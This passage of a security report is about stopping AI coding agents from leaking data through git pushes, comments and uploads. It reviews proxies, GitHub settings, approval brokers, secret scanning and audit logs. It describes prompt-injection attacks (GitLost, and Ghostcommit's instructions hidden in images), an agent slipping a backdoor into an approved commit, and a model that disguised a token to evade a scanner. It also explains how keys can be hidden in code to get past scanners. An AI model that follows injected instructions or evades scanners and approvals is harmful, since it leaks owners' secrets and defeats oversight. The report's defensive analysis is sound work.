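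Both checks need maintenance. The identifier check is specific to GitHub, so the developer has to understand how GitHub refers to repositories and keep up with changes. The operation list applies to other services too, but somebody has to decide which operations each agent needs. Haulos warns that every addition to the proxy's code makes an exploitable bug more likely.

Haulos rejected blocking GraphQL entirely as impractical, because gh uses it for routine work such as listing pull requests. Anthropic blocks it whatever token the request contains, so gh's usual commands for pull requests and issues don't work in Claude Code's cloud sessions, and the agent can't reach features that GitHub offers only through GraphQL. Anthropic makes up for much of this with built-in tools that can list pull requests and post comments, and the agent can use the REST API for other tasks. Blocking GraphQL therefore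 seems workable for a vendor that supplies replacements, but would be harder for a team whose scripts depend on gh.

OpenShell's example policy had the same gap as Airut. In March 2026, NVIDIA's version of the tutorial allowed every GraphQL request. By May, NVIDIA had limited changes through GraphQL to opening an issue, editing an issue and adding a comment. But OpenShell's GraphQL rules match only an operation's type, name and requested fields, not the repository, so the newer example still permits the operation that Claude used against Airut. An operator can remove those three operations from the policy and have the agent post through the REST API, where the path rule applies.

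### Restrictions on GitHub's side

A proxy protects only the traffic that goes through it. GitHub's own settings apply wherever the agent runs, but each one covers only certain accounts or repositories.

| Setting | Writes it can stop | Writes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit repository creation in the organisation | New public repositories under the company's name | New repositories in employees' personal accounts |
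| Let only organisation owners change visibility | A developer's token making a company repository public | The same change with an owner's token, or a copy uploaded elsewhere |
| Branch rules | Direct pushes, forced updates and deletions on protected branches | Pushes to other branches and repositories |
| Organisation policy on personal tokens | Use of classic or unapproved tokens on the company's private repositories | Use of those tokens on repositories outside the organisation |
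| Company-managed accounts | Public repositories and outside contributions from those accounts | Writes from any other account |
| Network rule that admits only company-managed accounts | Writes from other accounts over the company's network | Writes over SSH unless the company blocks it, from other networks, or to other code hosts |

A company needs the first two settings together, because the limit on creation applies only to new repositories. Without a limit on visibility changes, a person or agent could create a private repository and make it public later. A limit on visibility changes could have kept some company repositories private in the Nx attack, but it would not have protected repositories in employees' own accounts.

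Neither setting would have stopped most of the PixelLeak uploads, which went to employees' personal accounts. Token policies have the same limit. GitHub lets organisation owners refuse classic tokens, require approval for fine-grained ones and set a maximum lifetime. But once the company's files are in the sandbox, an agent can upload them to a personal account without accessing the organisation's repositories again.

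GitHub's Enterprise Managed Users feature deals with this more directly by letting a company create and control its employees' accounts. These accounts can read public repositories but cannot create them, and they cannot push code or post comments outside the company. If the PixelLeak agents had been using such accounts, GitHub would have refused to create the public repositories. The main drawback is that employees need separate accounts to contribute to open-source projects. If an employee keeps the token for a separate account on the same laptop, an agent may be able to use it.

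A company with managed accounts can also have its proxy insert a header with the company's identifier into each request to GitHub, which then refuses requests from accounts that don't belong to the company. This stops a malicious package from uploading files with an attacker's token, even if the operator has no list of permitted repositories. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header, and it cannot add one to an SSH connection.

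The network rule doesn't protect an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud unless the vendor sends the traffic through the company's proxy. Claude Code's Anthropic-hosted sessions, for example, connect from Anthropic's network, so a company that uses them depends on Anthropic's proxy and on its own account settings.

Unlike this rule, GitHub's IP allowlist restricts which network addresses can reach the company's private repositories. It can prevent a thief from using a stolen company token from an unlisted address, but it doesn't stop an agent inside the company from writing to somebody else's repository.

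An administrator can test these settings from the agent's environment, using a repository that contains only dummy text. The administrator can try to create a public repository, make the test repository public, and open an issue on a public project that the company controls outside its enterprise account. Repeating the issue test with a token from an unrelated account shows whether the network rule works.

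## Keeping the push out of the agent's hands

An operator can remove the agent's ability to push, rather than check its pushes with a repository-aware proxy. The agent then only prepares a change, which a person or a separate program publishes, so it needs no token that can write to the code host. The change can still contain private data, so a person or program has to check it before publication.

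### Network access during setup only

Codex's cloud version downloads what a task needs before the model starts work. A task has five steps, according to OpenAI:

1. Codex creates a container and checks out the repository at the chosen branch or commit.
2. It runs the user's setup script with internet access. If it is resuming a saved container, it can also run a maintenance script.
3. It applies the user's internet setting for the agent, which is off by default.
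4. The agent edits files, runs commands and checks its work.
5. The agent shows its answer and a diff, a line-by-line list of its changes. The user can then open a pull request or ask for more work.

With the default setting, the agent's commands can't reach GitHub in step 4. A malicious package that runs during the tests can't upload anything either, even with a stranger's token. The agent's changes stay off the code host until the user opens a pull request.

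The agent still decides what the diff contains. Suppose the project is public and the setup script downloads customer records for the tests. If the agent copies some of those records into a test file and the user doesn't notice, the user's pull request publishes them. The agent can also change a test so that it leaks data when a build job later runs it. OpenAI advises users to review the agent's work log as well as its output.

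The restriction makes unplanned work harder. If the agent finds that a package is missing, somebody has to add it to the setup script and run the task again. The agent also can't look up documentation online or read a related issue. Tests that log in to a private service may fail, because Codex removes the user's secrets before the agent starts. A setup script could get around this by saving a password in a file, but the agent could then read it.

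### A private clone and an outside fetch

Docker's agent sandboxes can keep the agent's commits in a private copy of the repository until a person collects them. In clone mode, according to Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes*, Docker creates a separate clone inside the sandbox, and the agent edits that clone instead of the developer's own files. The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The developer asks the agent to create a branch and make the changes there.
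2. The agent commits its work to that branch inside the sandbox.
3. The developer fetches the branch into the repository on their own machine.
4. The developer reviews the branch and pushes it with their own token.

The fetch gives the developer a fixed copy to review. If the agent changes its branch afterwards, the new version stays in the sandbox until the next fetch. A fetch copies commits but not the clone's git settings, which can make git run other programs. In Docker's direct mode, the agent edits the developer's own folder, so the developer's tools may act on a file as soon as the agent writes it.

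Clone mode doesn't block a push by itself. Docker says changes remain in the sandbox until the developer fetches a branch "or the agent pushes one to a remote". An operator who wants only the developer to push has to keep write tokens out of the sandbox and also block access to the code host, in case a malicious program contains its own token.

Another Docker arrangement, the "mountless" sandbox described in *Workflow patterns*, keeps the repository entirely inside the sandbox and sends branches to a remote repository for review. This requires a push from the sandbox, so an operator can't combine it with a ban on pushes.

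Clone mode also gives the agent read access to the developer's repository on the host machine. That folder may contain files that the developer never committed, such as a list of local passwords. An operator should check what the agent can see there before relying on the clone to hide anything.

Docker offers a compatibility setting for git programs that can't use the normal connection to the sandbox. It makes the repository and its history available on a local port without a login, so other accounts on the same machine, such as other users of a shared server, can read private code even if nothing is pushed.

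The agent controls the content of the branch, including its commit messages. If the developer runs the fetched code outside the sandbox, any test the agent altered runs with the developer's access. Reviewing the branch first reduces this risk.

The main drawback is that this setup takes more of the developer's time. Somebody has to fetch and push each branch, and the agent can't open a pull request, see the results of a build job or answer a reviewer's comment. A company that runs many agents overnight would need a trusted program to do the fetching, and rules for what that program may publish.

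### Requests that a separate job carries out

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses such a program. Teams use this product to run agents in build jobs, for tasks such as answering issues or updating documentation. The agent has permission to read from GitHub but not to write to it. Instead, it records structured requests, which GitHub calls "safe outputs", and separate jobs carry them out after the agent exits.

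For a pull request, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* and GitHub's *Threat Detection* describe this sequence:

1. The agent commits its changes locally and records a request for a pull request.
2. The workflow exports every commit since the original checkout as a patch, a file that describes the changes.
3. A detection job examines the request and the patch. By default it uses the same AI system as the agent.
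4. If the detection job finds no threat, a job with write permission checks out the target repository and applies the patch to a new branch.
5. That job pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

If the detection job reports a threat or fails to run, the workflow publishes nothing. The patch also omits the repository's older history, which a push to a new repository would include. The agent could still copy an old password into a new file.

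The workflow's author decides which operations the agent may request and how many. For pull requests, the defaults include:

- one pull request per run
- no more than 100 changed files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes
- a target branch that the agent cannot change
- draft status, which the agent cannot change either
- no changes to dependency lists, agent instruction files or build workflows

The size limit would stop a bulk upload of source code but not the upload of a stolen key. The last rule prevents the agent from rewriting a build workflow, but the agent can still edit ordinary source files and tests. By default, these pull requests don't start build jobs, so an altered test can't send data out before a person has looked at it. A team that supplies a token to start the jobs automatically would lose this protection.

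GitHub also tries to keep credentials away from the agent. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the tokens for the language model and for GitHub stay in separate containers. The publishing stage checks the agent's text and removes any secrets that it detects. It also removes links to domains outside the workflow's network allowlist, as GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains. Such a link can carry private data in its address, and the server's owner receives that data when a reader opens the link. The publishing stage always keeps links to GitHub's own domains.

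Safe outputs control only the writes that the workflow makes for the agent. If the workflow's author adds GitHub's domains to the agent's network allowlist, a malicious package could use a stranger's token to contact GitHub directly, bypassing the publishing job.

One permitted operation stores screenshots on a separate branch of the same repository, so those from a private project would stay private. This could meet the need that led to PixelLeak. By default, an agent can submit up to ten image files of up to ten megabytes each.

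GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some outputs can publish content or merge pull requests automatically, so "safe" doesn't mean that a person reviews the result. One experimental output merges a pull request after policy checks, and another approves a build job that was waiting for permission. If the author lists no outputs, GitHub still lets the agent create one issue per run unless the author turns this off. Anybody can read that issue if the repository is public.

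The separation also prevents the agent from reacting to what happens after it exits. When it records a request, it receives an identifier for the queued operation, not the finished issue or pull request. If other developers have changed the target branch in the meantime, the publishing job tries to merge their changes with the agent's. If the changes conflict, the job bases the pull request on the older version and leaves a person to resolve them. Routine dependency updates need an exception to the file rules, and large generated changes may need higher limits.

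### GitLost and the limits of permitted comments

In July 2026, the security company Noma showed that an agent could leak private data through one of these permitted outputs. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the demonstration, called GitLost, used a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and replied in a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

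Noma placed instructions in an issue on a public repository. The agent followed them and put data from a private repository in a public comment. The workflow allowed the agent to comment, and the agent posted the comment in the intended place.

GitHub says that the separation prevents even a fully compromised agent from directly modifying a repository. GitLost is consistent with this, because the agent only had to request a comment. The agent's read access was the control that failed. If the workflow had been able to read only the public repository, the agent would have had no private code to publish.

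At the time, GitHub had neither fixed the flaw in code nor documented it, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub had announced in March that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Such a rule could stop an agent that has read private repositories from writing to public ones. Until a workflow has one, an agent that replies in public should have no access to private repositories.

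### A broker that waits for approval

An agent can submit a proposed push to a broker, which works out exactly what the push would do and holds it until a person accepts or refuses it. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes and tests a broker with this approval step. The system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), is a single-author macOS prototype published in October 2026.

ZTAC addresses a weakness in many existing checks, which approve a name without verifying what it refers to. For example, a file called `config.txt` may be a link to a file of passwords. In an incident that affected six coding assistants, the approval window showed the name of such a link, so a careful reviewer could still have approved a change to the wrong file.

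The agent runs in a "cell", a sandbox from which it can contact only the broker. It can't open the project's files, connect to the network or start other programs by itself. The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. **Authenticate.** The broker checks the cell's digital signature and rejects a repeated request.
2. **Resolve.** It finds the actual file, program or network address that the request would use.
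3. **Decide.** It applies the operator's policy, which can allow the request, refuse it or require approval.
4. **Gate.** If the policy requires approval, the broker holds the request and shows the reviewer what it found in the second stage.
5. **Execute.** It carries out the operation on the same file, program or address.
6. **Record.** It adds a signed entry to a log. Each entry depends on the one before it, so a later alteration is detectable.

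Any program that the broker starts for the agent runs in a second sandbox based on the same policy. The program has no network access and can't start further programs.

The default policy lets the agent edit ordinary files, read the project's history and choose changes for a commit. The agent needs approval to read a file that probably holds credentials, edit a build workflow, make a commit or push. Commey did not test a push to a code host. ZTAC's git can exchange data only with repositories on the same machine, so a company would have to add a trusted way to send an approved commit to GitHub.

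### What the prototype stopped and what it cost

Commey tested ZTAC against 74 scripted attacks. Commey assumed the attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether each attack achieved its goal, for example by looking for a stolen value in a server's log. All 74 attacks succeeded when there was no defence.

Commey compared ZTAC with two simpler systems. The first was a tool allowlist, which permitted only certain file paths, git operations and hosts. The second added a command sandbox like those in existing products. The sandbox blocked network access for the programs the agent started and limited where they could write, but let them read any file.

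| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded with tool allowlist | Succeeded with command sandbox added | Succeeded with ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Planting files for other tools to use | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Sending network requests | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forging or repeating requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
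| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

ZTAC blocked the remaining 58 attacks. In both successful attacks, the agent disguised a key and sent it to an address that the policy allowed. ZTAC searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a credential, but it didn't detect the disguised keys. Commey suggests tracking private data as it moves through the system, or never giving one cell both private data and a way to send it out.

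The comparison favours ZTAC in the last three categories, where the simpler systems stopped none of the 21 attacks because they had no signed requests, no approvals and no sandbox around the agent process. ZTAC still did much better on the other 53 attacks, failing to stop two, while the system with a command sandbox failed to stop 35.

The command sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks in which the agent left a file in the project that an editor or git would later use outside the sandbox. The same risk exists wherever a developer opens the folder an agent has been working in, as in Docker's direct mode.

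Commey also ran the broker without the cell around the agent. All ten attempts to bypass the broker then succeeded, including one in which the agent edited the approval records to approve its own commit. A company that adds an approval step but leaves the agent its normal file and network access would have the same weakness.

Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced incidents that researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist let all ten through, and the version with a command sandbox let six through. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. Commey recreated how the incidents worked but did not run the affected products.

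ZTAC prevented some normal work. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight approval prompts, and four of seven longer workflows. Both simpler systems completed everything without a prompt. The three workflows that failed under ZTAC involved creating a separate Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and committing all edited files in one step. Many build tools start other programs, so the ban on doing so would affect projects well beyond those tested.

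The delays were small by comparison. A request through the broker took about 4 milliseconds, and starting Python took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running program would delay every other agent that shares it.

These results come from one small Python project. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, used an approximation of existing command sandboxes, and did not test a commercial coding agent. The code and raw results are public, so others can repeat the tests. A Linux version would need more work, because one of Linux's main sandboxing tools can't block individual files inside a folder it allows.

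### Why an approval must name the exact commit

While building ZTAC, Commey found that an agent could change a commit after a reviewer had approved it. Git builds a commit from a staging area, where a user or agent collects the changes to include. In the test, the agent staged a corrected typo and asked to commit it, and the reviewer approved. Staging needed no approval, so the agent then staged a second file containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. When the agent used the earlier approval, the broker committed both files.

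The broker had checked that the request was unchanged, but it had not checked the staged files. ZTAC now records the staging area, the current commit and the current branch with each approval for a git operation. It checks them again when the agent presents the approval, and refuses the request if anything has changed. An approval works only once, belongs to one cell and expires after ten minutes. When Commey removed the check for changed files and repository state, the backdoor attack succeeded again, and so did an attack that redirected an approved file request to a password file.

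A push approval could fail in the same way. Suppose a reviewer approves a push of a login fix, and the broker later pushes whatever is on the branch. The agent could add a commit containing customer records in between. To prevent this, the approval has to specify:

- **The commit identifier.** Git calculates it from the files, the commit message and the earlier history, so changing any of them produces a different identifier.
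- **The destination's full address.** Developers usually refer to a repository by a short name such as `origin`. Somebody can change the address behind that name after the approval.
- **The branch.** A commit that is private on one branch may become public on another.

When it pushes, the broker should also check that a private destination is still private, because none of these details would show a change in visibility. These requirements are inferred from the commit test. Commey warns that ZTAC's checks don't give the same guarantee for other git operations, such as merges, because they don't record every branch involved.

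In Docker's clone mode, the developer can avoid this problem by pushing the same fetched copy they reviewed. In GitHub's workflows, the agent has exited before the detection job starts, so it can't change the patch during the check. But the publishing job may combine the patch with newer code, so a reviewer should read the finished pull request rather than rely on the earlier check.

### Whether reviewers notice a leak

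An approval that names the right commit still depends on the reviewer paying attention. Constant prompts make people pay less attention, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's 84% cut in prompts should help, but that figure doesn't measure whether people made better decisions.

Fewer prompts can also mean that nobody sees a push. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands run without a prompt if they stay within its limits. If those limits allow access to github.com, a push to the wrong repository may also run without a prompt.

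ZTAC prompted for approval eight times in 46 operations, or about one in six. A simulated reviewer approved all eight, and Commey did not study how tired or accurate real reviewers would be. The 14 attacks that ZTAC held for approval are therefore not certain successes for the defence. If a reviewer had approved them all, as many as 16 of the 74 attacks could have succeeded. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks through, a larger increase than removing any other single defence caused.

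An attacker can also mislead reviewers. In ZTAC, an agent's request includes the agent's explanation of what it wants to do, which an attacker could write to sound harmless. The broker ignores this text when it applies the policy, but the reviewer sees it. ZTAC reduces this risk by also showing the reviewer the actual file or operation, but it can't judge whether a commit is harmful.

An operator can save the reviewer's attention for writes that could expose data. Commey suggests allowing commits on a scratch branch without approval. A local commit doesn't leave the machine, so a company concerned mainly about leaks could go further and require approval only before a push, a public comment or a change of visibility. The approval request should show the full destination and whether the public can read it. Reviewers in the PixelLeak cases had little reason to check either.

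## Scanning what a push contains

Secret scanning searches files or commits for text that looks like a credential and can block a push that contains one. A scanner can read every line of every push, which few reviewers do. Scanning works well on keys with a recognisable form but misses many passwords, and an agent or attacker can disguise a key so it no longer has that form.

### How a scanner recognises a credential

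The most reliable method is to look for a fixed prefix, such as the `glpat-` at the start of GitLab's personal access tokens. If enough letters and digits follow the prefix, the string is fairly certain to be a token, and the prefix also shows which service issued it.

Credentials without a prefix need broader patterns. A scanner may look for a quoted value assigned to a variable whose name contains "password", or for a database address that includes a login. These patterns also match made-up passwords in documentation and tests, so they produce more false alarms.

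Scanners can also measure how random a string looks, because computers generate most keys at random. A common measure is Shannon entropy, which depends on how often each character appears in the string:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here, pᵢ is character i's share of the string, and H is in bits per character. A 32-character key that uses each of sixteen characters twice scores 4. An eight-character password scores at most log₂ 8 = 3, which it reaches when all its characters are different. The ordinary English word "configuration" scores 3.24, so a threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag that word. Commit identifiers and file checksums score about as high as keys, though neither is secret.

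A scanner can test a suspected credential by trying it on the service that issued it. The software project QDash combines this check with a pattern search, according to its *Credential Scanning*. The scanner Gitleaks searches for patterns before each commit. A second scanner, TruffleHog, searches the git history on a server and reports only the credentials it has verified.

Live checks remove many false alarms but can hide a real leak. A scanner on an outside server can't log in to a database that accepts connections only from the company's network, so it can't verify that database's password. If the team has asked to see only verified results, it gets no warning.

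Credentials without a standard form made up more than half of the leaks that GitGuardian detected, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* (2025). GitHub's push protection, which blocks pushes that contain known kinds of credential, helps much less with these.

### Passwords in Claude Code's settings files

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that a feature in Claude Code had led developers to publish passwords on GitHub. When a developer approves a command by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project's folder. The rule may contain the exact command, including any password in it.

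iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro reproduced this with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models and attributed it to Claude Code rather than the models. A better model would therefore not fix the problem by itself.

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of commits by adding it to the developer's personal git ignore list. That list stays on one machine, so it doesn't protect copies of the project elsewhere. It also has no effect if git is already tracking the file.

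Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). It found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. Only 1,122 copies, or 1.1%, contained a real secret. These held 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 server logins and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One had exposed the owner's password for a medical-records database.

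When Apiiro widened its search to include older versions of the file, a separate settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved transcripts of agent sessions, the count rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the current settings files, but iTnews gives it as the number of files. The arithmetic supports iTnews, because 1,379 plus the 1,160 further secrets that InfoQ reports is 2,539.

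Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories (49%). The 1,105 repositories appear to be those with a secret in a current copy of the file, which would explain why the number is smaller than 1,994. The co-author credit shows that Claude took part in the commit, but not that it chose to include the file, since a developer may have asked it to commit everything in the folder.

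GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that developers who use Claude Code to co-author commits leak secrets at twice the baseline rate. This doesn't show that the agent causes the extra leaks, because those developers may work on projects that need more keys.

Apiiro did not test whether the credentials it found still worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key did. GitGuardian did test credentials in its study of the settings file. The study covered everything developers had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files they later deleted. Infobae reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 repositories, and that 5,343 of them, or 17%, worked when detected. Monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, a drop that GitGuardian could not explain.

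Most of the exposed files were probably not written by hand. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 of the leaks and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that Claude Code's permission prompt writes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued instead that people must have created the files by hand, since Claude Code tells git to ignore the ones it creates.

### Why common scanners missed the passwords

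Gitleaks flagged 564 (50%) of the 1,122 files with a secret, and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%). Only 300 files were flagged by both scanners. A team that ran both would still have missed 215 files, or 19%.

According to Apiiro, scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". Such a password has no prefix and may be too short to score highly for randomness. A pattern that expects a variable and a quoted value may also miss it, because it sits in the middle of a longer command.

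Scanner developers could add rules for commands that take a password. But Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files, chat transcripts and deployment notes, so developers would have to keep finding and covering new places and formats. Cherny said Anthropic planned to try basic secret scanning inside Claude Code. Unless that scanner parses commands better than Gitleaks and TruffleHog do, it will miss many of the same passwords.

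Two of Apiiro's recommendations don't require recognising a password. Developers can store the password in an environment variable, so that the command contains only the variable's name. They can also approve a general form of a command instead of its exact text.

### Where to put the scanner

An operator can scan a change in the sandbox before the agent commits it, at a proxy during the push, or at the code host before it accepts the push. Where the scan runs determines which pushes it covers and who can turn it off.

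| Where the scan runs | What it can read | What it misses | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files that are about to enter a commit | Commits and uploads by programs that skip the scan | The developer, and usually the agent |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | The full push, if the proxy decrypts and unpacks it | Pushes over SSH or by a route around the proxy | The proxy's operator |
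| Code host | The full push, combined with the files it already has | Pushes to other hosts, and to repositories where the owner has not turned scanning on | Whoever controls the setting for the repository, group or server |

Scanning in the sandbox catches a password before it enters the project's history, so the developer can simply remove it. But a developer can skip the check, as the technology blog TurboGeek points out, and so can an agent with the same control over git. A malicious package can bypass the check by uploading the files itself.

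A check built into the agent has a similar gap. Anthropic's security guidance plugin for Claude Code examines the code that Claude writes and commits during a session, but according to GitLab (2026), it doesn't examine commits the developer makes from their own command line.

The agent can't turn off a scanner that runs in a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy can also apply the company's rules when the agent pushes to a stranger's repository. The company's own code-host settings wouldn't catch that push, and neither would a local check if it were skipped.

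To scan the push, the proxy has to rebuild the files from the packfile. Git often stores a changed file there as a set of differences from a version that the server already has, and without that version the proxy can read only fragments of the new file. The proxy could keep its own copy of each repository, or it could act as a git server that receives the whole push, scans it and then sends it on.

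A scanner should check every commit in a push, including those whose changes no longer appear in the final files. If one commit adds a password and the next deletes it, the push still sends the commit with the password.

The code host already has the earlier versions, so it can easily rebuild the files, but by then the data has left the company's network. If the host rejects the push, the public can't read the password, but the host's servers have still received it.

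GitLab offers several such checks. An administrator can forbid a file name, and GitLab then rejects any push that adds a file with that name, according to its *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*. This would stop a new copy of Claude Code's settings file even if no scanner could recognise the password inside. But the rule doesn't check changes to files the project already tracks, so if the settings file is already there, a later push can add a password to it.

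When an administrator sets the file-name rule for a group, GitLab copies it only to projects created afterwards. Older projects stay unprotected unless the company sets the rule on them separately.

GitLab's Secret Push Protection reads the contents of every push and rejects known token formats, whatever the file's name. It would probably catch a GitLab token in the settings file but miss a database password that looks like an ordinary word. On GitLab.com, users can turn it on for a single project or a whole group. On a company's own GitLab server, an administrator must allow it first, according to the Japanese edition of GitLab's guide, *Claude Codeの「次回から確認しない」が招くシークレット漏洩を防ぐ方法*.

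A company can also set a scanning policy that individual projects can't disable. The scan runs in build jobs and on a schedule, so it finds a secret after the host has accepted the push. It detects the same token formats as Secret Push Protection. GitLab (2026) says that nobody can bypass scans applied from outside the repository, but a scan can still run and fail to recognise a secret.

On GitHub, the person pushing can normally override a push-protection block by giving a reason, unless the organisation requires someone else's approval. A team whose agents use developers' tokens should require that approval, because otherwise the agent may have the same right to override the block as the developer.

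Some leaks never appear in a push. In the Comment and Control demonstration, for example, agents posted credentials in comments. According to GitLab's *Secrets schützen* (2026), GitLab separately checks the descriptions of issues and merge requests (its equivalent of pull requests). This check runs in the user's own software, so an agent that posts through the API would probably bypass it.

Scanning at the code host also misses packages that a developer or agent uploads directly to a registry. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera checked about 46,500 npm packages and found Claude Code's settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files contained live credentials. A scan of the finished package before upload could have caught some of these credentials, but a scan of the git repository might have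 missed them, because a package can include files that git ignores.

### Ghostcommit and disguised secrets

An attack called Ghostcommit evaded scanners by changing the form of the stolen data. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it on 11 July 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

In the Ghostcommit attack, the attacker submits a pull request with instructions hidden in an image. The project's policy files refer to the image, so a coding agent may open it and follow the instructions. A human reviewer may read the code and skip the image, as Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) points out.

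The attack targets the project's `.env` file, which often contains passwords and keys. In the demonstration, the agent re-encoded the secrets as ordinary values in source code, and scanners did not flag them. If the repository is public, the attacker only has to read the commit and reverse the encoding.

Many projects have no careful reviewer who might question the unexplained values. The researchers examined 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories and found that 73% of the merged ones had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. That percentage depends on what they counted as substantive, and it may be lower in companies that require approval for every change.

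An agent may also disguise a credential without instruction from an attacker. OpenAI reported that after a scanner blocked an internal model's attempt to use an authentication token, the model disguised the token and wrote that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

### Why a better scanner cannot close the gap

A scanner can detect particular disguises, but a secret is so small that an agent has many places to hide it. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, which is 0.8% of a commit that adds 100 lines of 40 characters (about 4,000 bytes).

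In hexadecimal, the key is 64 characters long and looks as random as a SHA-256 checksum, which has the same length and which developers use to verify that a file hasn't changed. A routine update to a project's dependencies can add dozens of these checksums. A scanner could recalculate each one from its package to check it, but the key could still be in many other places in the commit.

An agent can also encode a secret in how it writes code, without including the secret as a separate value. Each choice between two equally acceptable ways to write something can carry one bit, so 256 such choices could convey a whole 256-bit key in code that works normally. A scanner that blocked every commit with that many choices would block most useful work.

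Proprietary source code is much larger than a key, but it has no signature that marks it as secret. A private billing program may use the same language and libraries as an open-source one. A proxy could use git's identifiers to recognise exact copies of the company's files, but changing a single character in a file would defeat this check.

Even an exact match doesn't prove a leak unless the proxy also checks the destination. The same applies to customer records and internal screenshots like those in PixelLeak.

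Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can stop the program from saving files or sending messages, but the owner may still need some output, such as a bill for the service, and the program can hide private data in the bill.

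Lampson thought that strict limits on the bill's form could reduce such a leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures. He also described covert channels, which are effects not intended for communication. For example, one program can vary how heavily it uses the computer while another measures the changes. His simplest complete solution was to isolate the program from all others, which he considered impractical in many cases.

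Like the bill, an agent's commit has to leave the sandbox for the work to be useful, but it is much harder to restrict. If each bill could leak 20 bits, it would take thirteen bills to leak a 256-bit key. The 4,000 bytes in the example commit could hold 125 such keys.

Lampson's argument is about a program that is trying to hide data. Most accidental leaks aren't disguised, which is why Gitleaks and TruffleHog together could flag 907 of Apiiro's 1,122 files. Scanning is therefore worth using against accidental leaks of recognisable credentials, even though it can't reliably stop a disguised key or the theft of source code.

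The operator has to stop the leaks that scanning misses by controlling where the agent can push. A proxy that refuses pushes to a stranger's repository blocks a key, disguised or not, without having to recognise it. That doesn't help if the agent's assigned repository is public, so the operator then has to keep private files and credentials out of the sandbox, because a disguised key can get past a scanner, as happened twice in the ZTAC tests.

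## Detecting and responding to unwanted writes

No proxy, reviewer or scanner stops every unwanted write, and many agents run on laptops without any of these controls. An operator can look for the remaining leaks in four kinds of record, all of which have gaps. The most serious gap is that a company's audit log usually omits activity on its employees' personal accounts.

### Where a write leaves a record

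| Record | Useful fields | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent session | The user's request, the agent's commands and replies, a session identifier | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Proxy log | Method, host, path, program, decision | Traffic that goes around the proxy, and data that leaves from another machine |
| Code host's audit log | Event, account, repository, token, time | Writes outside the company's organisations, unless the company manages the accounts |
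| Public activity on the code host | Account, repository, commit identifiers, time | Private repositories, and accounts that the company cannot link to an employee |

The session record is the most likely of these to show why an agent made a write. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (July 2026) announced such a record. It contains prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agent, command-line program and editor extensions, but only companies with managed accounts can get it. They can have GitHub send the data continuously to their own log system, or request the last 48 hours. A company that relies on requests could lose the record of a Friday leak by Monday. GitHub also trims long records to fit a 1 MB limit, according to its *Audit log events for agents*.

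A session record shows that the agent installed a package, but not necessarily what the package's script did next. A proxy log can show the script's network requests if they go through the proxy. It can also reveal uploads that don't use git. For example, the refused upload in NVIDIA's OpenShell tutorial was a PUT request to GitHub's API, which an alert limited to git pushes would have missed.

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the name of each event in the audit log, such as `git.push` or `hook.create` for a new webhook. Typical fields include the account, the repository, the token's identifier and `actor_is_agent`, which marks actions by an AI agent. If the event came from an agent session, GitHub adds the session's identifier, so an investigator can look up what the agent was doing. The agent marker and session identifier help in investigating Copilot's actions, but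 probably not those of an agent that pushes with a developer's token.

### What the audit log leaves out

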